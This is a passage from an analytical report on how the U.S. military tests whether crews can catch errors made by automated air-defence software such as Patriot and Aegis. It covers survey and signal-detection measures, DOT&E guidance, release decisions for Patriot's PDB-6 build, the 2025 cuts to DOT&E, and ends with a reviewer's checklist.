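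| Understanding | Could any of those tracks be a returning friendly aircraft? | The scenario's flight plan |
| Projection | What will the software do in the next ten seconds if nobody acts? | A replay of the software from the moment of the freeze |

Guessing inflates the results. If 80% of operators correctly answer whether the battery is in automatic mode, and those who don't know guess between two options, only about 60% know the answer and half of the other 40% guess it correctly. An open question, such as the one about the next ten seconds, is harder to guess correctly. Evaluators can also ask how sure operators are, because operators who are wrong are less likely to check if they feel certain.

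A question can also change what it measures, because an operator who has just had to name the firing mode will probably pay more attention to it for the rest of the run. Testers can hide that question among others, but a crew that has been through several freezes will start to prepare for them. Asking questions while the run continues creates a different bias. The operators who are too busy to accept a question may be the ones who have lost track of the battle, so evaluators would lack the answers they most need.

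Stopping a battle also makes the test less realistic, and live aircraft cannot be paused in flight. Green and colleagues suggest adding short trials to the main operational test, either in a simulator or as a separate exercise of less than a day. This is a sensible compromise for Patriot, whose crews already spend much of a test responding to simulated targets. However, the crew's awareness may be better in a short trial than it would be 20 hours into a real deployment.

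The review also proposes a method that would not interrupt anyone. Commanders already list their essential elements of information, the facts they most need from their units, and evaluators could score how accurately and quickly a crew reports them. An air-defence version might score whether a battery tells the battalion that its IFF has failed. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated this method yet.

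### What the crew does

Recorders in the cabin and the range's record of each aircraft allow evaluators to score a crew's behaviour without asking anything. Four measures are especially relevant to human control:

- **Time to detect a wrong classification:** the time from when the false label appears to the operator's first sign of doubt, such as a query to the software or a hold on the track.
- **Wrong recommendations accepted:** the share of mistaken recommendations that end in a launch.
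- **Correct recommendations rejected:** the share of real threats that the crew declines to engage.
- **Mode errors:** actions that make sense only in a different mode, such as readying a launcher as a precaution in automatic mode.

Average detection times can be misleading because they leave out the errors a crew never detects. Suppose one crew notices six of ten false labels in an average of 8 seconds and misses the other four. A second crew notices all ten, in an average of 11 seconds and never later than 15. The first crew has the better average, but if crews have 15 seconds to act, the second would stop all ten shots. Evaluators should count how many false labels a crew detects within the time available.

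Mode errors pose a similar problem, because an operator can be wrong about the mode for hours without doing anything that reveals it. A test could record no mode errors only because no one had reason to operate the launchers. Asking operators about the mode during a freeze can expose the mistaken belief before it leads to a launch.

A good result may also come from luck. An operator busy with another track may spare a friendly aircraft without noticing it. Green and colleagues therefore warn against inferring awareness from performance alone. Eye-tracking might show whether the operator looked at the evidence before deciding, and the review describes it as promising, but an operator can look at a flight path without understanding it.

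Watching what operators do is still the best way to find out which part of the job is failing. In an early user test of IBCS, DOT&E found that soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the engagement and identification authorities, partly because the software was immature. A low SUS score might have shown that the soldiers disliked the system, but not that they had trouble with this essential task.

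### Separating skill from readiness to fire

A crew can reduce its wrong engagements by getting better at telling friendly aircraft from threats, or just by firing less. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between the two. It requires both the share of real threats that the crew engages in the test (the hit rate) and the share of friendly aircraft that it engages (the false-alarm rate).

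Suppose the software recommends firing at 200 tracks. Half are real threats, and half are friendly aircraft with a false label. Three crews produce these invented results:

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats engaged | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Friendly aircraft engaged | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Ability to tell them apart (*d′*) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
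| Reluctance to fire (*c*) | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last two rows come from these formulas:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. Shares below 50% give negative values, so 20% becomes −0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. For crew A, *d′* is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5, and *c* is −½ × (1.64 − 0.84), or −0.4.

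Crews A and B are equally good at telling the tracks apart, but crew B is more reluctant to fire. It wrongly engages 5 friendly aircraft, compared with crew A's 20, but lets 20 threats through, compared with crew A's 5. Someone who counted only the friendly aircraft would therefore rate crew B far above crew A. Crew A could probably get crew B's results if its commander told it to be more careful. To match crew C, it would need better training or better evidence on the screen.

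The choice between A and B depends on what the crew is defending and how often each kind of track appears. In a campaign with 40 real missiles and five friendly aircraft that the software mislabels, the same rates would give these averages:

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft engaged | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Missiles left unopposed | 2 | 8 | 2 |

A commander who prefers crew B accepts six more unopposed missiles to save an average of 0.75 friendly aircraft. The commander cannot use signal detection theory to decide whether that is worthwhile, but the theory shows that new orders alone would reduce one kind of loss only by increasing the other.

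It also reveals when a crew isn't making decisions. A sleeping crew engages nothing in semi-automatic mode and everything in automatic mode. In both cases its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, so it has shown no ability to tell the tracks apart.

The calculation assumes that the evidence for threats and for friendly aircraft follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of radar tracks. If a crew engages no friendly aircraft, the formula gives an infinite value, so evaluators have to apply a small correction. The results are also imprecise when there are few trials.

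### DOT&E's guidance on surveys

DOT&E issued guidance on surveys in June 2014. According to Grier, it advised testers to use surveys for usability, workload and users' opinions of the system, and to choose academically established ones where they exist. Testers should measure time and accuracy directly. Grier concludes that they should not use surveys to measure situation awareness.

This was a large change from existing practice. In a review of earlier operational-test surveys, 35% of the questions were about the system's performance and functions and only 2% were about workload. One asked users to agree or disagree that "The GPS was accurate." A similar question for Patriot would ask whether the software had classified tracks correctly, and an operator who believed a false label would answer it wrongly.

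The Army had doubts about parts of the guidance, and DOT&E replied to its test command in *Discussion on the Use and Design of Surveys* (2015). Michael Gilmore, then the director, warned against relying on focus groups because soldiers may adopt the opinion of the group or of their commander. He cited a recent test in which a commander spoke first and many subordinates apparently adopted the commander's view. A group of ten soldiers may therefore provide only one independent observation.

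Gilmore therefore wanted soldiers to fill in written surveys first and discuss the reasons for their answers afterwards. The survey could include the statement "I would take this system to war", with six levels of agreement. There had been some debate about this question, and Gilmore told the Army not to drop questions just because someone expected a negative answer.

Two years later, Gilmore was still dissatisfied with how testers gave surveys. DOT&E's *Survey Pre-Testing and Administration in Operational Test and Evaluation* (2017) names the SUS and the NASA-TLX as examples of established surveys, and reports that the quality of questions had improved. But test plans often failed to specify who would answer them and under which conditions. If half the crews fill in the NASA-TLX after a quiet run and the other half after a heavy attack, evaluators cannot tell whether a difference in scores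 comes from the crews or the conditions. Gilmore asked for a detailed plan at least 60 days before each test, and asked testers to try out any new survey on people outside the test team first.

A later director planned to update the guidance. DOT&E warned that systems that are hard to use or add to operators' workload could make missions less effective, and noted that the Navy had named poor integration of people and equipment as a key factor in two ship accidents. DoD's *T&E Memoranda Archive* lists a September 2019 memorandum, whose title covers more than surveys, as replacing the 2014, 2015 and 2017 documents: *Guidance for Testing and Evaluating Human-System Interaction*.

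In 2023, nine years after the original guidance, Green and colleagues wrote that operational tests still relied mostly on surveys to measure situation awareness.

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems goes further. It requires testers to evaluate usability, how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether users can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". The last requirement is very close to the problem of a crew facing a false label. The manual also lists workload, but defines it as how much work the system can handle, so a tester who followed that definition could report on workload without measuring the strain on any operator.

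The manual sets no pass mark for any of these abilities, and there may be no agreed way to measure some of them. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

### The user-jury criticism

An Army manager asked Hawley how 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot could have missed the problems behind the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley's team reviewed the available assessments and test reports back to the mid-1980s. Some of the problems had begun to appear in test results, but Hawley found no discussion in them of whether operators could still supervise the software effectively or needed greater expertise.

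He partly blames the methods. Early assessments relied on a "user jury", usually a panel of recognised experts who completed questionnaires and interviews, and on the Pentagon's human-engineering standard, which covers matters such as controls, displays and symbols. These methods were reasonable for a system only slightly more automated than Hawk. But as software took over more of the work, the operator's job changed from running the equipment to supervising it, and the assessments stayed much the same. Assessors could use a checklist to confirm that the missile symbol was easy to read, even if the crew had no way of knowing that the symbol was wrong.

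The questionnaires were also weak because operators who are new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know", as Hawley puts it. A soldier who has never heard that Patriot can mistake an aircraft for a missile has no reason to complain that the display hides the evidence. Experts can have the same blind spot if their experience is with an older build. During the PDB-6 test, Hawley's team still met testers who thought questionnaires could mostly cover operators' effect on performance.

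When problems with operators came up, officials tended to dismiss them as isolated training issues to fix later. Hawley writes that most were never addressed. So better measurement alone would not have been enough, although a count of wrong engagements is probably harder to dismiss than a low questionnaire rating.

Hawley belonged to the group he criticises, which makes his account more credible, but he reviewed its work when he already knew from the shootdowns what to look for. He objects to questionnaires only when they are the sole evidence of how operators affect performance.

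DOT&E's case for surveys is compatible with that. A ten-item survey is cheap, and established ones such as the SUS need no trial run before a test. Because the questions are standardised, evaluators can compare one build with the next. Surveys can also show what a log of switches cannot, such as that an operator rejected a correct recommendation because the display was hard to read.

DOT&E, however, defended surveying inexperienced operators more firmly than Hawley might like. In 2014, the Army worried about asking soldiers for opinions on matters outside their experience. Gilmore replied that newly trained operators are the system's users, so their responses are valid "by definition", and that evaluators can compare answers from people with different levels of experience.

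New operators are the best judges of whether a screen confused them, and leaving them out would make Patriot look easier to use than it is. But they are poor judges of whether they understood the battle, because that depends partly on things they failed to notice. Comparing beginners with veterans helps only if the veterans know about the faults that beginners miss. Even a large, well-designed survey of both groups before 2003 might have missed Patriot's classification errors, because the Army had not told crews about them.

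### High usability with wrong engagements

Grier uses the Vincennes shootdown and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island to illustrate the gap between what operators believe and what is true. A hypothetical test of a new Patriot build shows how good survey results could hide such a gap.

The developers replace several crowded windows with one large label, a recommendation and a button to approve it. Operators like the change, typically answering 5 to the odd SUS items and 2 to the even ones, for a score of 87.5. Their average NASA-TLX score falls from 70 to 40, and they rate their own situation awareness highly. But the scenario includes 20 friendly aircraft that the software labels as missiles and that do not answer the radio challenge, and the crews approve shots at 16 of them.

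The operators can give these scores honestly. The system was easy to use, and they felt confident because nothing on the screen indicated that a label might be wrong. If evaluators reveal the mistakes before handing out the survey, the scores will probably drop, but they will then partly measure how the operators feel about being told.

Suppose the developers then add the evidence for each label and make the crews check doubtful tracks against the friendly return routes. The crews now approve only 4 of the 20 wrong shots and still engage nearly all the real missiles in time. But they find the extra step tiresome, so the SUS score falls to 75 and the workload score rises to 55. If the requirement were a SUS score of at least 80, only the first version would pass.

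## Deciding whether to field a software build, and retesting it after changes

A fault in how the crew and the software work together can be well known to the testers and still have no effect on whether crews in the field get the new build. Patriot's PDB-6 is the best-documented example.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

In the Army, a programme manager develops and upgrades the system and asks for "materiel release", the formal permission to give equipment or software to units. An independent evaluator assesses the test data. Under the rules in force in 2007, as Hawley describes them, the manager had to write a "get well" plan if a test found a fault in the equipment. Release depended on the plan, and the evaluator monitored its progress.

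The Navy divides the work similarly. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a ship's programme manager leads the test planning and pays for most of the testing, while a separate Navy command runs the operational tests. The manager therefore pays for tests that may disrupt the programme's budget and schedule.

DOT&E's director has more freedom because, under the U.S. Code's *Title 10 Armed Forces*, the director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the services must promptly send the director all their operational test results. But the director cannot veto a release. Congress must have DOT&E's report before full production, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. A new build for radars and launchers that the Army already owns may not involve a production decision, which would leave the choice to field it largely to the Army.

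The people who decide have roughly four options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Crews met every requirement, including the limit on wrong engagements | A fault too rare to appear in the test appears in war |
| Conditional release | Units can work around the known faults, and someone has a deadline for fixing them | The deadline passes and the build stays in service |
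| Release with one mode restricted | Crews did well in one mode and badly in another | A unit forgets the restriction or lifts it under pressure |
| Return to development | Even well-trained crews cannot catch the software's errors | Units keep the old build and its faults |

If crews approve 5% of wrong recommendations about aircraft in semi-automatic mode but fail to stop 40% of them in automatic mode, the Army could release the build and forbid automatic fire at aircraft. A software lock would enforce this ban more reliably than an instruction in a manual. However, a battery facing a mass cruise-missile attack might need the lock removed quickly.

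### What followed the PDB-6 test

The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the training standard prepared them for. Hawley explains that this meant Patriot had become too complex for its operators to use effectively unless training changed. The test had also reproduced the kind of friendly-fire engagement that the build was supposed to prevent.

The request for conditional release nevertheless contained what Hawley calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly left out the crews' errors and the training problems. Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release, on the promise that fixes would come later. The Army had not yet acted on similar problems from earlier tests or the 2003 war.

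There was a reasonable case for releasing PDB-6, because it contained fixes for software faults that had surfaced in 2003 and units would have had to wait for them if the Army had sent the build back. A conditional release might have been right if the conditions had covered the crews, for example by requiring each unit to pass an air-battle test before receiving the build. But officials are unlikely to set conditions for a problem that the request doesn't mention.

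Hawley is the only source for this account of the request, but later evidence supports him. DOT&E also found inadequate training in the tests of the next three builds.

### How "a training issue" gets through

Hawley's explanation is that the Army had a working procedure for following up equipment faults and none for the rest:

| | Fault in equipment or software | Fault in training or procedures |
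|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding | The programme manager | The commands in charge of schools and units |
| Do they have to reply with a plan? | Yes | No |
| Does release depend on the plan? | Yes | No |
| Who checks progress? | The independent evaluator | Nobody in particular |

The evaluator of PDB-6 judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from either the command that ran the Army's schools or the one that ran its units. Apparently only the operations staff at Army headquarters had that authority.

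How officials classify a problem therefore largely determines whether anyone has to act. Suppose crews in a test approve shots at 8 of 20 friendly aircraft that the software has misidentified as missiles. If officials call this a software fault, the programme manager has to plan a correction. If they call it a training issue, the evaluator informs two other commands and the release can go ahead. Calling it a training issue also suits the manager because somebody else has to pay for the remedy.

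Reporting crew performance under supportability has a similar effect. Supportability mainly concerns whether the Army can keep a system running in the field. If the same crews also destroy 19 of 20 real missiles, the system performance section can show a 95% success rate, while the eight shots at friendly aircraft appear in the supportability section, which fewer decision-makers will read closely.

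Sometimes the training label is correct, and the Army can test this. It could give the crews the extra training it intends to fund for every unit, then test them on new scenarios of the same difficulty. If they now approve one wrong shot in 20, training is a good remedy, and units should complete it before they get the build. If they still approve six, the display or the classification rules probably need work. The Army would need more than 20 tracks to be sure, since a drop from eight to six could easily be due to chance.

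Other Army systems had this problem too. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's finding in 2003 that the Army "continues to field new equipment without adequate training". In 2006, Army testers told the Army's second-highest officer that they saw no sign that units could spare the time, people or money to learn a new set of digital command systems properly. Hawley accepts that units can make up for poor training as they use a system, but this is less likely for a Patriot crew, which may never practise the critical decision on a real target before the outcome matters.

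The Navy's warfighting development centres write the procedures that ships use in combat, and they need test results to write them well. But GAO found that Navy policy does not ensure that organisations representing the fleet consistently take part in planning the tests. The Navy rejected GAO's recommendation to correct this.

### What to retest after a change

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires tests after a system changes, but it is mostly concerned with the weapon itself. A crew can lose control of a shot because of changes elsewhere:

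| Change | How it could weaken the crew's control | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | The software makes new kinds of error, or errs so seldom that operators stop checking | The share of wrong recommendations the crew catches, using the new errors |
| Display or controls | Operators miss a warning or cannot find the stop command | Knowledge of the current mode, and time to stop a launch |
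| Procedures | An extra approval takes up the time for checking | The whole engagement, against the clock |
| Sensors or data links | Two reports of one false track look like confirmation | False and duplicate tracks, and the loss of a link |
| Crew size or experience | Nobody is free to question a label | Heavy attacks and long shifts, with the new kind of crew |

The last kind of change is the easiest to overlook. When the Army merges two specialties or moves experienced operators to another unit, the software stays the same, so the programme manager may see no reason to retest.

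A full operational test after every change would be impractical. The Army's approach to IBCS allows quarterly software updates. Ruling out an error rate of 5% or more takes at least 59 error-free trials with friendly aircraft, so the Army would have to run at least 236 trials a year to test every quarterly update this way.

The Army could instead start by running both versions of the software on the same 10,000 recorded tracks. If the new version labels 30 of them differently, testers can study those 30 and present the worst cases to crews. If every label, display and countdown is the same, a short check with one or two crews might be enough. But a replay cannot show how operators' habits change over months of using the software, so it would still need a full test from time to time.

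If testers compare each version only with its predecessor, small declines can add up to a large one. Suppose a version passes its retest as long as the crew's catch rate falls by no more than two percentage points from the previous version. After five updates, the rate could drop from 95% to 85% without any version failing. If the software makes five mistakes in a campaign, the expected number of wrong engagements would then triple, from 0.25 to 0.75. Testers can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed limit.

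GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also recommends frequent small tests for weapons in general. GAO wants the Pentagon to involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, collect users' opinions throughout and use "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of a system. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but the two sets of policies that cover most weapons spending largely omitted them. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

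For air defence, repeated contact with users is probably the most valuable of these practices. A crew that tries an unfinished version can find a confusing warning while programmers can still change it easily. A digital twin would be useful for replaying tracks, but it can't show whether an operator will believe a false label.

### Aegis: ships sail before the assessments are complete

The Navy has several versions of Aegis at sea at once. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, a review of the 2025 fiscal year, covers six releases in the Baseline 9 series and Baseline 10, which is required on ships with a newer radar.

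| Version | Ship in the review | State of the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2.1 | Cruiser USS Chosin | Tested in March 2025, but ship problems cut the test short |
| 9.2.3 | Destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. | Not operationally suitable, according to a March 2025 report |
| 9.2.4 and 9.3 | None | The Navy was still preparing the test plan |
| 10.0 | Destroyer USS Jack H. Lucas | Tests began in fiscal 2024 and should end in fiscal 2028 |

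DOT&E expects to report on the whole Baseline 9 series after tests end in fiscal 2027. The Navy took delivery of the Jack H. Lucas in June 2023, so its crew may use Baseline 10 for about five years before DOT&E can judge it. This is partly because the Navy does not expect to accredit its new set of simulators for Baseline 10 until fiscal 2028.

The finding on version 9.2.3 comes from an early fielding report, which DOT&E writes when a service puts a system into use before testing is complete. DOT&E attributed the poor rating to low reliability and availability. Its judgement of how well this version performs in combat is classified.

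Unreliable equipment can contribute to bad decisions, as it did on the Gettysburg, though an unsuitable rating for reliability does not show that crews make bad decisions with the software. DOT&E had recommended the year before that the Navy correct the unstable software behind the crew's displays, and it repeated the recommendation in 2025.

The Navy has reportedly spent more than $55 million on Aegis repairs since the Gettysburg shootdown. That shows it took the faults seriously, but not whether a crew would now make a better decision. A direct test would put a fresh watch in a simulator where IFF has already failed, have friendly jets return unexpectedly, and check whether the crew holds fire. DOT&E's public review does not mention the shootdown or the IFF faults, though the Navy may have tested the repairs in secret.

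Live missile tests would not answer this question either. When a test would be too dangerous with people aboard, the Navy uses a remotely controlled ship, so the test provides little evidence of how a crew would identify a missile. The Navy needs this ship to show that a defensive system can hit a missile at close range, but GAO found that it had no clear plan to replace the ageing vessel.

### The cuts at the testing office

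On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganisation of DOT&E. In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025) reported that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

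GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, examined the effects. The table adds up GAO's figures for civilian positions:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
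| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* puts the office's original size at 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, while Military Times gave 94 staff, including 12 military members. The cut to 30 civilian positions was therefore 66% or 76%, depending on the starting figure. By January 2026, a quarter of the positions missing from GAO's table had returned, but few of them were in land warfare.

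The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. The staff cuts don't account for all of the decline, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. But officials also removed some because they decided oversight was no longer necessary.

The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to a contractor's test data for about two months. They warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Their warning is plausible, despite their obvious interest in a larger office, because in January 2026 the office had only eight authorised civilian positions to cover Aegis and every other naval weapon on the list.

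Hegseth argues that slow delivery is dangerous too. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." GAO's own figures support the complaint about delay. In 2025, the Pentagon's major programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, up from ten in 2019. The services also have their own testers, so some duplication is likely.

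Hegseth's argument is hard to apply to air defence because an untested crew is itself an operational risk. A new build may save lives by stopping a new missile, but it may also lead to deaths if its operators approve shots at friendly aircraft. GAO also believes that testing does not cause most of the delay, and compares tests to a "canary in the coal mine" that reveals a programme's unrealistic plans.

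DOT&E had its full staff when it reported training shortfalls in build after build of Patriot software, and the Army still did not correct them. Restoring the staff would therefore not be enough unless someone could also make a release depend on crew readiness. But without DOT&E's reports, Congress and the public would have known much less about the problem.

Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were made partly because DOT&E planned to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield for the United States.

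### The missing reports and Congress's response

By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Pentagon identity card to read them. An official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real possibility, but removing old reports offers little protection because copies are easy to find. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found on 17 August that the files were still on the Pentagon's site without links to them, and published its own copies.

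Losing future reports would matter more, because outsiders learned from the annual reports that Patriot's simulators could not model IFF and that crews had overheard the launch times. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told Hegseth that the law requires an unclassified version without limits on distribution. They asked him to reverse the cuts and restore the reports, and wrote that the Pentagon had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations from December.

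Congress may require part of this. The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' defence bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), included a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, whose civilian posts the reorganisation had eliminated. The 8 December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), adds the availability of annual reports to that section. It also has a section on an alternative path for testing certain programmes, so Congress may support faster testing as well as more openness.

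### A reviewer's checklist

The test report needs to include answers to all the questions below. If one is missing, the crew may still be in control, but a reviewer has no good grounds for saying so.

| Question | An answer that is not enough |
|---|---|
| Do the build, firing modes, procedures and crew size in the test match what units will use? | The report identifies only the build |
| How many friendly aircraft with false labels did the crews face, and how many did they engage? | The crews destroyed most of their targets |
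| How many real threats did the same crews fail to engage? | The crews engaged no friendly aircraft |
| Did some friendly aircraft fail to answer the radio challenge? | The simulator included friendly aircraft |
| Could operators name the mode in mid-battle and predict what the software would do next? | Operators rated their own awareness highly |
| How often did crews stop a wrong launch in the time available? | The average reaction time was short |
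| What did crews do when IFF, a data link or a display failed? | The equipment met its reliability target |
| How skilled were the crews beforehand, and will other units get the same training? | The crews completed the course |
| How many different crews took part, and what error rate can the results rule out? | The test included many runs |
| Who must correct each "training issue", by when, and does release depend on it? | The Army has informed the responsible command |
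| Which later changes will require another test with crews? | Engineers will check each new version |
| Who outside the programme approved the test, watched it and could publish a disagreement? | The programme office reviewed the results |
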